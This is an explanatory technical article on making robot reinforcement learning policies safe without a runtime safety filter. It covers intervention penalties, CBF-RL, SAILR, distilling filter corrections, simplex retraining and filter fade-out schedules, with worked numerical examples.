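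## Does penalising interventions teach a policy to be safe without the filter?

Behind a filter, an unsafe proposal and its correction can earn the same reward. An intervention penalty breaks the tie by deducting something whenever the filter changes an action. The learner then maximises the sum of

$$r(s,\phi(s,a)) - \lambda\, p(s,a),$$

where $\phi(s,a)$ is the executed action, $p$ is 0 if the filter leaves the proposal alone and positive if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

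### Three forms of penalty

The simplest penalty deducts the same amount for every intervention. A second deducts the squared size of the correction, and a third deducts the amount by which the proposal would break the control barrier function's rule, $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$. The table shows all three, with $\lambda = 1$, for the robot whose speed the filter caps at its distance from the wall. The robot is 2 metres from the wall, and the rows are the four policies that earned equal returns without a penalty.

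| Proposed speed (m/s) | Constant | Squared correction | Barrier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 64 | 8 |

Each of the three penalties makes the safe policy the best one, but they differ in how well they guide a policy towards it. A constant penalty is as flat as the filtered reward. Lowering a proposal from 10 to 9 doesn't reduce the penalty, so the policy learns only if random exploration happens to reach safe proposals. The squared penalty guides the policy strongly far from the limit but very weakly close to it. At 2.1 metres per second it deducts only 0.01, although an excess of 0.1 was enough to make the unfiltered robot touch the wall. The barrier penalty has the same slope everywhere above the limit.

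On a quadrotor, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by penalising the squared correction. They point out that this penalty works with any filter that outputs a corrected action, whereas a penalty built from one filter's internal rule does not carry over to others.

### The ideal case

They also argue informally that an optimal penalised policy never proposes an action that the filter would correct. A short proof makes this exact. Assume that the filter leaves safe actions unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. It then leaves its own corrections unchanged too:

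$$\phi(s,\phi(s,a)) = \phi(s,a).$$

Take any policy $\pi$, and let $\hat\pi(s) = \phi(s,\pi(s))$ be the policy that proposes whatever the filter would have executed. Both execute the same actions behind the filter and so earn the same task reward, but $\hat\pi$ never pays the penalty. If $J$ is the expected return including penalties,

$$J(\hat\pi) = J(\pi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t p(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

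If $\pi$ has any chance of triggering the filter, the last term is positive and $\pi$ is not optimal. An optimal policy therefore never triggers the filter. Without the filter it takes the same actions, visits the same states and stays safe.

The proof holds for any positive $\lambda$. The penalty also doesn't reduce task performance at the optimum, because the best policy for the task has a corrected version that performs just as well.

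### Where the proof stops applying

Training rarely finds the exact optimum. If a policy's penalised return is $\varepsilon$ below the best possible, the equation gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t p(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda}.$$

Suppose the best return is 100, the policy achieves 99, and $p$ is 1 for each intervention. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the policy could still trigger a discounted total of 10 interventions per episode. With $\lambda = 10$, the bound falls to 0.1, which still allows an intervention in up to 27 percent of 100-step episodes when $\gamma$ is 0.99. So a policy within 1 percent of optimal may still be unsafe without its filter. A heavier penalty tightens the bound only if training still gets equally close to the optimum, and it may not. For example, Thumm and colleagues' shielded robot prioritised avoiding the shield over everything else once the penalty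 was large enough.

Random exploration can make even the best policy aim at an unsafe action. PPO usually draws continuous actions from a bell curve centred on the network's output. Suppose the robot at the wall earns 1 point per step for each metre per second of executed speed and loses points equal to the squared correction ($\lambda = 1$), and its proposals scatter around its aim with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. If it aims exactly at the cap, half of its proposals are too slow, which reduces its reward by an average of 0.04 points per step. The other half are too fast, but the filter trims them to the cap and the penalty averages only 0.005 points per step. The best aim for a single step is therefore above the cap, by about 0.09 metres per second. If engineers then switch off both the filter and the scatter, the robot will exceed the cap at every distance and touch the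 wall.

This is consistent with the proof because the learner can't choose the corrected version of the policy. That version would put half or more of its proposals exactly at the cap, which no bell curve can do. With ten times the penalty, the best aim moves to about 0.02 below the cap. The penalty's weight therefore matters a lot in this example, although in the ideal case any positive weight would be enough.

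A network can also fail to match the filter's limit because the limit has sharp corners, such as where a different obstacle becomes the nearest. A smooth approximation tends to round off these corners, deviating to one side of the limit or the other.

The proof also covers only the states that the policy reaches behind the filter. In other states, no penalty has ever corrected its proposals.

The penalty's effect also depends on the quality of the filter. If a filter keeps a drone 5 metres from buildings when 1 metre would be safe, a penalised drone learns the 5-metre margin and keeps it even after the filter is gone. If the filter overlooks a danger, it doesn't intervene, so the penalty doesn't teach the drone to avoid that danger.

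Penalising interventions helps a policy behave safely without the filter but doesn't guarantee it. Hamilton and colleagues trained docking agents with a penalty and then removed the filter; some averaged about one violation per episode and others about 150. Every quadrotor policy that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained with a penalty still broke constraints without the filter.

### CBF-RL, step by step

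CBF-RL, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2025, combines a control barrier function filter with a penalty and aims to produce a policy that needs no filter at deployment. In its simplest version the policy controls a robot's velocity directly. Let $v$ be the proposed velocity, and write

$$a = \nabla h, \qquad b = -\alpha h,$$

where $\nabla h$ is the direction in which $h$ rises fastest, which usually points straight away from the nearest obstacle. The barrier rule becomes $a^\top v \ge b$. Each training step then goes as follows:

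1. The policy proposes $v$.
2. The filter computes $a$ and $b$ and checks the rule.
3. If $v$ breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with the nearest velocity that satisfies it, $v_{\text{safe}}$, using the earlier projection formula for a single linear limit.
4. The simulator executes the safe velocity and returns the next state and the task reward.
5. The algorithm adds a safety term, computed from the original proposal, to the reward. PPO later updates the policy on the total.

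The formula in step 3 is the exact solution of the quadratic program, so the filter needs no numerical solver. That matters when 4,096 simulated robots train in parallel.

The safety term combines a barrier penalty with a second penalty based on the size of the correction:

$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min(a^\top v - b,\, 0) + \exp\!\left(-\frac{|v - v_{\text{safe}}|^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1.$$

Both parts are 0 for a safe proposal. The exponential part deducts at most 1, while the first part keeps growing with the excess.

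Suppose the robot is again 2 metres west of a wall, with $\alpha = 1$, and proposes moving at 3 metres per second east and 1 north. The filter changes this to 2 east and 1 north. The first part of the safety term is −1, and the second is −0.98 with Yang and colleagues' value of 0.5 for $\sigma$. Their navigation task multiplies the total by 100, which deducts 198 points. The robot can gain at most 20 points per step for progress towards its goal, and a collision deducts only 1 point, so most of the incentive to be safe comes from the safety term.

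The paper's theorem addresses a technical gap. The barrier rule describes continuous motion, but a simulator moves in steps of length $\Delta t$. For a robot that obeys the rule at each step, and that remains in a bounded region,

$$h_k \ge (1 - \alpha\Delta t)^k\, h_0 - \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha \Delta t},$$

where $h_k$ is the value of $h$ after $k$ steps and $\mu$ is the largest error from treating $h$ as a straight line over one step. This error shrinks faster than $\Delta t$, so the last term vanishes as the steps get shorter. For a gently curved $h$, a robot moving at 1 metre per second and steps of 0.01 seconds, the term might come to 5 millimetres.

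The theorem justifies using the simple formula during training. It applies to a controller that already obeys the barrier rule, and does not guarantee that the learned policy will obey the rule without the filter. It also requires a smooth $h$, but the navigation task uses the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, which has a kink wherever two of them are equally near.

### The navigation results

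Yang and colleagues trained four policies to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles, so that they could separate the effects of the filter and the penalty. One policy had ordinary training, one had the filter, one had the penalty and one had both. Training the penalty-only policy still used the filter's calculation to set the penalty, but the simulator executed the policy's proposed actions uncorrected. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random environments.

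| Training | Run with the filter | Run without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | not reported | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The penalty accounts for nearly all of the success without a filter. Adding it to ordinary training raised the success rate without a filter by 40.5 points, and adding it to filtered training raised that rate by 54. The penalty also greatly reduced the gap between running with and without the filter, but the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty still lost 6.3 points when it ran without the filter.

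The filter's contribution is much less clear. The policy trained with both the filter and the penalty beat the penalty-only policy by 0.8 points. If the two sets of test runs were independent, the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

A second comparison favours the filter more. Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's velocity, with a standard deviation of 20 percent of its top speed. The policy trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded 91.7 percent of the time when run without the filter, against 87.6 percent for the penalty-only policy. The 4.1-point difference is about three standard errors, so the choice of test environments probably doesn't explain it.

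The paper does not state how many times the team trained each policy, so smaller differences might be due to the choice of training run. The effect of the penalty is 40 points or more and is far less likely to disappear if the policies were retrained.

The filter's clearer benefit came during training. Both filtered policies learned quickly and avoided violations, whereas the robot trained with only a penalty had to be allowed to collide. On real hardware, that alone could justify the filter. In a simulator, the reasons to use it are faster learning and the result with disturbances.

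### From a dot to a humanoid

Yang and colleagues then applied CBF-RL to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot whose policy sets target positions for 12 leg joints 50 times a second. A barrier function for the whole body would be very hard to write, so they wrote one for a simplified model of each task. For obstacle avoidance, the model is a disc moving across the floor, and $h$ is its distance from the nearest obstacle. For stair climbing, $h$ is the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the front of the next step, which the toe might hit.

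The team trained the policies in simulation, then ran them on the real robot without further training or a filter. When commanded to walk into an obstacle, the robot changed its velocity and went around it. It then climbed wooden stairs with steps 14 centimetres high. The robot used a camera to locate the obstacles, but it couldn't see the stairs and had to judge them from the movement of its joints. On steps 30 centimetres high, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the CBF-RL changes, but it climbed up and down with the CBF-RL policy. It also managed two kinds of concrete stairs outdoors.

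These tests show that a penalised policy can work on a complicated robot without a filter. The paper gives no success rates for the hardware, so we can't tell how often the policy fails. We also can't separate the effect of the filter from that of the penalty, because the comparison policy on the high stairs had neither. The stair task also added a reward for lifting the feet to suit the next step and a penalty for foot impacts, both of which could help a robot climb.

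### Ending the episode at the first intervention

CBF-RL lets the episode continue after a correction, whereas SAILR, the method of Wagener and colleagues, ends it at the first intervention.

Its filter compares two risks. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ estimate the chance of eventual failure, with later failures discounted, if the agent takes action $a$ and a backup policy $\mu$ then takes over. Let $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ be the estimate if the backup takes over immediately. The filter intervenes when

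$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a threshold of 0 or more. The left side is the advantage, a standard term for how much an action differs in value from a policy's usual choice. Here a high advantage is bad, because it means extra risk.

Suppose the robot has slid onto ice, where the backup has a 30 percent risk of failure and the proposed action 31 percent. A filter with a fixed 10 percent limit on total risk would block both, although the backup is only one percentage point safer. The advantage rule with $\eta = 0.05$ lets the agent continue. It also permits at least one action in every state, since the action with the lowest estimated risk is never riskier than the backup.

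When the filter intervenes, the backup steers the real robot to safety, but the training data omits the backup's actions. It contains only the blocked proposal, a penalty (−1 in the main theorem) and a final state, after which the agent earns no further reward. This surrogate problem has no separate safety constraint, so any standard algorithm can train on it.

Suppose training produces a policy whose return in the surrogate problem is $\varepsilon$ below the best possible. Replace each of its blocked actions with a permitted one. The new policy never pays the penalty, and it collects at least as much task reward, because its episodes continue where the old ones ended and rewards are never negative. The old policy's expected penalty can therefore be no more than $\varepsilon$. With a penalty of size $R$, its discounted probability of triggering the filter is at most $\varepsilon/R$. An unfiltered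 run is identical to a filtered one until the first intervention, so

$$\text{risk without the filter} \le \text{risk with the filter} + \frac{\varepsilon}{R}.$$

The full theorem also bounds the filtered risk. For $R = 1$ the result is

$$\text{risk without the filter} \le \bar Q(d_0,\mu) + \frac{\min(\sigma + \eta,\, 2\gamma)}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\bar Q(d_0,\mu)$ is the backup's estimated risk from the starting states and $\sigma$ limits how much the estimates can understate the risk from one step to the next. The backup only has to be safe from the start of an episode, not from everywhere, and it can be useless at the task.

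The bound is tight only when $\sigma$ and $\eta$ are tiny. In one experiment $\gamma$ was 0.99 and $\eta$ was 0.08, which makes the middle term at least 8. A probability can't exceed 1, so the theorem gave no guarantee there. The bound is informative when $\eta = 0$ and the risk estimates are accurate.

The theorem also depends on rewards never being negative. If a robot loses a point for every step and has 50 steps to go, it may learn to trigger the filter deliberately, because ending the episode with a penalty of 1 loses fewer points than continuing. A separate bound limits the loss of task reward, but this bound grows with the probability that the filter would have blocked the best policy, so an over-cautious filter can lead to a larger loss here too.

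### When the filter intervenes too late

The guarantee of at least one permitted action is essential. In Wagener and colleagues' example without it, an agent chooses between a route with no reward and a route that gives a reward of 1 but leads to a state where the only action causes a failure. The filter blocks that action, but only once the agent is in that state. With a penalty of $R$, the second route is worth $1 - \gamma R$, which is positive if $R$ is less than $1/\gamma$. The optimal policy then takes the second route and incurs the penalty, and it fails every time if the filter is removed.

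A bigger penalty solves this example but not the general problem. If 500 harmless steps separate the reward from the dangerous state, then with $\gamma = 0.99$ a penalty of 100 is discounted to 0.66 when the agent makes its choice, so the agent still prefers the one-point reward. The filter intervenes too late, like one that lets a car coast towards a wall until braking can't stop it.

The same problem appeared in a simulated test with the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner rewarded for speed and required to keep one part of its body within a set height range. One filter predicted the height one step ahead and used a slightly narrower range for caution. Another planned 16 steps ahead. Wagener and colleagues trained eight policies with each filter, then ran them without intervention. Policies trained with the one-step filter had broken no constraints during training but were consistently unsafe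 on their own, while those trained with the planning filter were consistently safe. The researchers think the one-step filter probably left some states with no permitted action.

Varying the penalty supported this explanation. Any penalty above zero taught safe behaviour with the planning filter, much as in the ideal case, but the penalty had to be fairly large with the one-step filter. For both filters, larger penalties made the unfiltered policies safer and lowered their return.

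In the other task, a small robot earned reward for circling quickly but had to stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. The backup policy braked the robot to a stop. Across ten training runs per method, three versions of SAILR earned more reward than the constrained-learning methods compared with them, and were safer both during training and when run without the filter. This held even for a version that modelled the robot with half its true mass.

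That tolerance for error came partly from a cautious risk measure, which rose as the robot approached the edge of the strip. When the team counted only actual failures as risk, the version with the correct mass still trained safely and earned a high return, but the other two no longer did both. As training went on with the wrong mass, violations accumulated, and the unfiltered policy earned a lower return and became less safe.

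## Can the filter's corrections be distilled into the policy?

An intervention penalty reduces each correction to a single number. The safe action that the filter computed for that state is more informative, and the policy can learn to copy it. This is called distillation. It is a form of supervised learning, in which a network adjusts its weights until its outputs match the right answers paired with its inputs.

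### The corrected action as a target

In its simplest form, distillation adds four steps to ordinary training:

1. Collect a set of states $D$, from filtered training runs or from elsewhere.
2. In each state $s$, compute the policy's proposal and pass it to the filter.
3. Store the filter's output, $y(s) = \phi(s, \pi_\theta(s))$, as the target for that state.
4. Adjust the policy's weights $\theta$ to bring its proposals closer to the targets, then repeat with the updated policy.

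The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is the average squared distance between proposal and target. Engineers add it to the loss of the reinforcement learning algorithm with a weight $w$:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + w\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\, |\pi_\theta(s) - y(s)|^2.$$

Suppose the robot 2 metres west of a wall proposes moving at 3 metres per second east and 1 north, and the filter changes this to 2 east and 1 north. A penalty on the squared correction deducts 1 point. The deduction doesn't show which velocity component the filter changed, so the learner has to try other proposals and compare their rewards. Distillation compares $(3,1)$ with $(2,1)$ directly, so it lowers the eastward output and leaves the northward one unchanged. For a robot with 12 joints, each correction gives a separate error for each joint.

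Distillation also avoids the vanishing gradient. Unlike the filtered return, the distance to the target depends on how far a proposal exceeds the limit. The target is also held fixed during each update, so computing the gradient doesn't require differentiating through the filter.

A penalty does have the advantage that it can teach the policy to avoid situations in which the filter would step in, because reinforcement learning takes future penalties into account. The distillation loss only teaches the policy what to do once it is in such a situation.

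### Which states should the policy learn from?

A network that copies a teacher usually trains on the states the teacher visits. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, explain why this fails for a car. The network never copies the teacher perfectly, so it eventually drifts into a state the teacher would have avoided. The training data contains nothing like that state, so the network's next action is unpredictable.

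A policy that copies a filter has the same problem, because filtered runs contain no examples of what to do just beyond the limit. If the policy runs without the filter and a small error brings the robot 5 centimetres too close to a wall, the policy has no example of how to back away.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It starts with a policy trained on the teacher's own states and then repeats three steps:

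1. Let the policy act, sometimes sharing control with the teacher, and record the states it reaches.
2. Ask the teacher what it would have done in each of those states.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train the policy again.

The policy's mistakes therefore produce examples of how to recover. Ross and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this kind of training finds a policy that performs well in the states it visits.

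DAgger needs a label for every recorded state, which is a lot of work if the teacher is a human driver. People also steer badly when the car doesn't respond to their steering, so some of the labels are poor. Zhang and Cho's extension, SafeDAgger, trains a second network to predict when the learner's steering will differ from the teacher's by more than a threshold. When the network predicts such a difference, the teacher takes over and labels only those states.

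Zhang and Cho tested this in a racing simulator with a learner that saw only camera images and a programmed teacher that knew the positions of the other cars. After ordinary supervised training, the learner drove perfectly as long as the teacher could take over, which it did 7 percent of the time on empty roads and 11 percent in traffic. They describe the learner as perfect after three rounds of SafeDAgger. DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of labelled images, chosen at random from those it had collected. The tests covered only three tracks, with up to three laps on each. The second network predicts disagreement with the teacher rather than danger and does not account for braking, so it is not a safety filter in the usual sense.

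A safety filter is a more convenient source of labels than a person because it can label as many states as computing time allows, including states that no robot has visited. Labeling unvisited states matters on real hardware, where letting the unfiltered policy act, as DAgger does, could cause the accidents that the filter is there to prevent. Gadipudi and colleagues avoid this problem by generating synthetic near-collision states and using the filter to compute the right action in each.

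The data should also cover what happens after a correction. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, a control barrier function filter often pushed robots trained on demonstrations into unfamiliar states from which they struggled to recover. A filter that slowed the robot but kept it on its planned path achieved a 51 percent higher success rate in simulation.

### Adding up earlier corrections

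Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, train a separate network to reproduce the filter's past corrections. In training round $k$, the executed action is a sum of three terms:

$$u_k(s) = u_k^{\text{RL}}(s) + u_k^{\text{bar}}(s) + u_k^{\text{CBF}}(s).$$

The first term is the output of the reinforcement learning policy. The second comes from the network that learns the corrections accumulated in earlier rounds. The third is whatever correction the filter still has to make.

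Suppose the policy proposes 3 metres per second when the robot is 2 metres from the wall. The filter subtracts 1, and the second network learns to output −1. If the policy proposes 3 again in the next round, its proposal and the network's output add up to 2, and the filter does nothing. If the policy now proposes 4, they add up to 3, the filter subtracts another 1, and the network's new target is −2.

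Cheng and colleagues use this design mainly to speed up learning, because each policy update then starts from what the robot actually did. Calculating the sum of past corrections exactly would require storing every earlier policy and solving a quadratic program for each one, so they use the network to approximate it. Each correction depended on both the state and a randomly chosen proposal, but the network receives only the state, so it learns a typical correction for that state.

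They tested the method on a pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The filter's initial model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40 percent, and a statistical model learned the discrepancy from data. In runs that the paper presents as representative, the filter held the pendulum at the edge of its safe range under the first policy. By the last round, the filter made no corrections. In a second task, the method controlled the fourth car in a line of five and never broke the 2-metre minimum distance. Without a filter, almost all trials included collisions.

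The finished controller still contains all three terms, and its safety guarantee comes entirely from the third, the filter. The filter solves its quadratic program at every step, so the system stays in the safe set with high probability however badly the second network approximates past corrections. The filter may still be needed even if it stays inactive for a whole run, because a different starting position or a gust of wind could trigger it. Cheng and colleagues kept the filter on in their tests.

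### Retraining after a takeover

In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) also use interventions to improve a neural controller, but they chose not to copy the corrections. Their simplex filter consists of a decision module and a backup called the baseline controller. The baseline takes over whenever the network proposes an unrecoverable action, meaning one after which the baseline could no longer guarantee safety. While the baseline is in control, the network keeps proposing actions, and the system simulates the outcome of each one instead of executing it. Unrecoverable proposals receive a large penalty, and reinforcement learning updates the network. The decision module later returns control to the network.

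Phan and colleagues argue that training on the baseline's actions would teach the network to imitate the baseline and could lower its performance. For example, their baseline for a small rover brakes to a stop and then drives off in a randomly chosen safe direction. Their baseline for an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes, switches the insulin off. Distillation makes more sense with a filter that picks the safe action nearest to the policy's proposal, because the target then changes the proposal only as much as needed for safety.

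They also compared two methods of training a pendulum controller, using one off-policy and one on-policy algorithm. The first method replaced unrecoverable actions with the baseline's and trained on the replacements. The second penalised the unrecoverable action and ended the episode. After a million training steps, the controllers trained on replacements took an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average, while the penalised controllers took none in 500 steps.

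This result isn't evidence against distillation. The replacements were used as ordinary reinforcement learning records, and Hamilton and colleagues' PPO agents did badly when trained on similar records of executed actions. Such a record includes the reward the replacement earned, but no term in the training objective moves the network's proposal towards the replacement. Phan and colleagues' network also learned nothing about the value of its own unsafe proposals.

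Retraining worked well on the rover. The baseline controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting positions. Retraining had cut the share of runs with an unrecoverable action from 10 percent to 0.8 percent and raised the share that reached the target from 86.5 to 97 percent. Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped less. For the artificial pancreas, a deliberately undertrained controller took an unrecoverable action in every one of 1,000 runs, and the retrained one took none. Each run ended at the first such action, so the rates of unrecoverable actions measure how often the filter would have stepped in. The accident rate without the filter should be no higher under the same conditions.

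*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), a later simplex paper, favours training on the baseline controller's action because this needs no simulation and so takes less computation.

In Phan and colleagues' design, the decision module and baseline controller are permanent. They protect the system from the network's remaining unrecoverable actions and trigger its retraining. Without them, the network would lose its safety guarantee and stop improving.

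### Replacing a filter for a team of robots

Gadipudi and colleagues, by contrast, want to remove the filter altogether. Their control barrier function filter requires the state and proposed action of every robot in the team. With 20 robots, the filter takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, while the learned policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and needs no communication.

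Their method differs from the simplest form of distillation in two ways. First, the target is the filter's correction of an action proposed by a simple reference controller rather than by the policy. This controller heads for the goal and steers around obstacles. Second, 40 percent of the training states are synthetic, with robots placed within 0.6 metres of an obstacle, a wall or one another and heading towards it. Another 30 percent come from filtered runs, and the rest are such states with random changes to the robots' positions and speeds. The policy also learns from the task reward through IQL.

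The table shows the effect of distillation. All policies trained with three robots and ran without the filter. Collision figures are percentages of episodes, and goal figures are percentages of robots that reached their goal.

| Training | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 |
| SAC and distillation | 0 | 95.4 | 13.0 | 99.6 |
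| IQL | 8.0 | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 |
| IQL and distillation | 0 | 93.4 | 7.0 | 99.6 |
| Distillation alone | 0 | 93.2 | 2.0 | 92.6 |

With three robots, distillation eliminated collisions under both algorithms. It also greatly reduced collisions among 16 robots, probably because the synthetic states included close encounters that filtered runs lack. Fewer robots reached their goals in the three-robot tests because they sometimes waited at narrow gaps. Even with the filter, robots reached only 95 percent of their goals in those scenes, and the unfiltered policies came close to that rate.

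Lowering the weight on the distillation loss helps robots reach their goals but can cause more collisions, and tests with three robots showed only part of this trade-off. With three robots, cutting the weight from 100 to 10 raised the goal-reaching rate from 93.3 to 97.9 percent, and there were still no collisions. With 16 robots, however, the same change raised the share of episodes with collisions from 1.3 to 36 percent.

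Gadipudi and colleagues also compared their distillation method with CBF-RL, Yang and colleagues' combination of filter and penalty. With one robot, both methods had collisions in at most 4 percent of episodes. With three robots and four obstacles, CBF-RL had collisions in 5 to 67 percent of episodes, depending on the robots' dynamics and sensing, and distillation had them in 0 to 8 percent. This is weak evidence that distillation beats penalties in general, because the team rebuilt CBF-RL on SAC instead of PPO and tried only three penalty weights, with one training run for each. In the hardest scenes, their version of CBF-RL reached at most 13 percent of goals even with the filter on, so it had not learned the task.

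### When the average of two safe actions is unsafe

If the same input appears with different targets, a network trained to minimize squared error learns their average. Suppose a drone is flying straight at a tree. In half of the training examples the filter steers the drone left at 1 metre per second, and in the other half it steers it right at the same speed. A policy that always dodges left has an average squared error of 2, because it is right half the time and off by 2 metres per second the other half. A policy that flies straight on is always off by 1 metre per second, so its average squared error is only 1, and training therefore produces this policy even though it hits the tree.

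This could happen with a predictive filter whose search sometimes finds a plan to the left and sometimes to the right. It is less of a problem with control barrier functions whose limits are linear in the action, because the average of two permitted actions is also permitted. Gadipudi and colleagues' reference controller always steers clockwise around obstacles, which keeps the targets consistent.

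Averaging can still produce unsafe actions when the filter uses information that the policy doesn't have. For example, suppose two robots face each other 2 metres apart in a corridor, and the filter limits their closing speed to 2 metres per second at that distance. If both robots' proposed speed is 2 metres per second, the filter slows each to 1. If the right robot's proposed speed is zero, the filter lets the left one move at 2. The left robot's policy can't observe the other's proposed speed, so if both cases are equally common, it learns the average, 1.5. When two robots with this policy meet, they close at 3 metres per second, which exceeds the limit even though every target they learned from was safe.

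Gadipudi and colleagues prove that no policy with only local information can match these targets exactly. To avoid this problem, they make each robot responsible for half of the limit and add a training penalty for exceeding that half. In the corridor, each robot would stay at or below 1 metre per second whatever the other one does. This is safe, but slower than necessary when the other robot is standing still.

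In the team's one failed test flight, two drones met in a narrow opening, and the policy's commands brought them into contact. The paper attributes the contact to the policy rather than the drones' flight accuracy, but does not establish whether averaging was the cause.

### Small errors at the limit

A filter that makes the smallest possible correction gives the policy a target action exactly on the safety limit. If the policy is equally likely to err in either direction when copying that action, half its errors will be on the unsafe side. A safety margin can absorb these errors. In one version of Gadipudi and colleagues' simulation, $\alpha$ was 3 per second and the filter kept robots 7.5 centimetres from obstacles. A policy that never broke the barrier rule by as much as 3 × 0.075 = 0.225 metres per second, about a tenth of the robots' top speed, would never touch an obstacle.

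The distillation loss measures average error, however, and a policy with a small average error may still make a large one occasionally. Gadipudi and colleagues address this with a bound on the probability of hitting a given obstacle at any one step:

$$\Pr(\text{collision}) \le \frac{C\, \mathbb{E}[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2}.$$

Here $\nu$ is the amount by which the policy breaks the barrier rule, averaged over the training states, and $\rho$ is the safety margin. $C$ accounts for the difference between the training states and the states the policy visits without a filter. If the target obeys the rule, $\nu$ can't exceed the distance between the policy's action and the target, so a low distillation loss limits the probability of a collision. The paper says the training loss "certifies the safety of the filter-free policy".

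The numbers from their own audit don't support such a strong claim. For teams of five robots, the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the target was 0.49 metres per second, and the largest value of $C$ measured for obstacles was 0.83. The bound is then

$$0.83 \times \left(\frac{0.49}{0.225}\right)^2 \approx 3.9,$$

which gives no information, because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound improves if $\nu$ is measured directly. It was only about 0.05 metres per second, since most of the policy's errors didn't break the rule, and the bound falls to about 4 percent per step. Over a 1,000-step episode, adding up the steps again gives a number far above 1. The robots actually collided in 0.7 percent of episodes.

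The loss is more useful for comparing policies. Across 21 policies, those with a higher loss generally had more collisions, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But the loss describes only the states in the training mixture. Policies with a loss of 0.012 had collisions in 0.7 percent of episodes with five robots and 16.3 percent with 16. Measuring $C$ for the larger team requires running that team without the filter, which may be unsafe.

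### Copying the filter's mistakes

Distillation also copies any errors in the filter's model. In the earlier example, the car is 8 units from a wall at a speed of 4. If its worn brakes take off only 0.8 units of speed per second instead of 1, it needs 10 units to stop. A filter that assumes full braking power still treats this state as safe, and a policy that copies it will brake too late and hit the wall at a speed of about 1.8.

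The filter would make the same mistake if it stayed on, but engineers who discover the problem can fix the filter by correcting one number, whereas they would have to retrain the policy.

In some states, the filter has no safe action to return. Gadipudi and colleagues found this with simulated robots that control their acceleration and so can't stop instantly. In some of the synthetic states, a robot was so close to an obstacle and moving so fast that no permitted acceleration could satisfy the barrier rule. The filter then returned an action that broke the rule as little as possible. Copying that action may soften a collision, but a low loss in such states doesn't show that the policy is safe.

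### What a safety proof would require

A filter's guarantee depends on checking the policy's proposed action at every step and replacing it if necessary. A distilled network doesn't perform this check, so the filter's proof doesn't apply to it, even if the network matched the filter in every test.

Engineers would need a separate proof for the network and robot together. For robots whose speed the policy sets directly, the bound on $h$ from Gadipudi and colleagues suggests proving that the policy breaks the barrier rule by at most a small amount $\bar\nu$ in every state where $h \ge -\bar\nu/\alpha$ for all obstacles, walls and pairs of robots. Robots that start in such a state then avoid collisions as long as $\bar\nu/\alpha$ is smaller than the safety margin.

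Proving something about the network at every state is difficult. Testing it at individual points leaves gaps, so the proof also needs a limit on how much the network's output can change between those points. Three robots moving in a plane have six position coordinates, and dividing each coordinate into 100 intervals produces a trillion cells to check for just one arrangement of goals and obstacles. Formal methods that bound the network's output over a whole region can reduce the number of cells, but it still tends to grow quickly with each added coordinate.

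The proof also has to cover sensor errors, delays and differences between the model and the real robot, and engineers would have to repeat it whenever they retrained the network. Gadipudi and colleagues extend their theorem to robots with momentum, which are harder still, but the error from moving in discrete time steps can use up most of the safety margin. With a 10-centimetre margin, robots came 8 to 10 centimetres too close in a simulated worst case. The team therefore relies on tests for these robots, including the drones they flew.

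Checking the policy's current action is much easier than proving that all its actions are safe. Each robot can calculate from its own sensor readings how much its proposed action violates its share of the barrier rule, without solving a quadratic program. Gadipudi and colleagues plan to monitor this violation during operation to decide which states need more distillation. Such a monitor could detect an unsafe action, but stopping it would require a safe alternative, which would make the monitor a safety filter.

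## Can the filter be withdrawn gradually during training?

A policy that loses its filter after training can't learn from the consequences. If engineers withdraw the filter during training, unsafe actions start to have real consequences that the learning algorithm can respond to. The policy may then learn to act safely without the filter, but with some accidents along the way.

### Ways to withdraw a filter

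The simplest plan is a fixed schedule. Let $p$ be the probability that the filter is active. Engineers decide in advance how $p$ falls with training time $t$, for example in a straight line or exponentially:

$$p = 1 - \frac{t}{T} \qquad \text{or} \qquad p = e^{-t/\tau}.$$

Here $T$ is the length of the fade and $\tau$ sets how quickly the filter fades. With $\tau$ at 1,000 episodes, the filter is active 37 percent of the time after 1,000 episodes and 5 percent after 3,000. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses both formulas to fade out an action pruner, which guides exploration and is not a safety filter.

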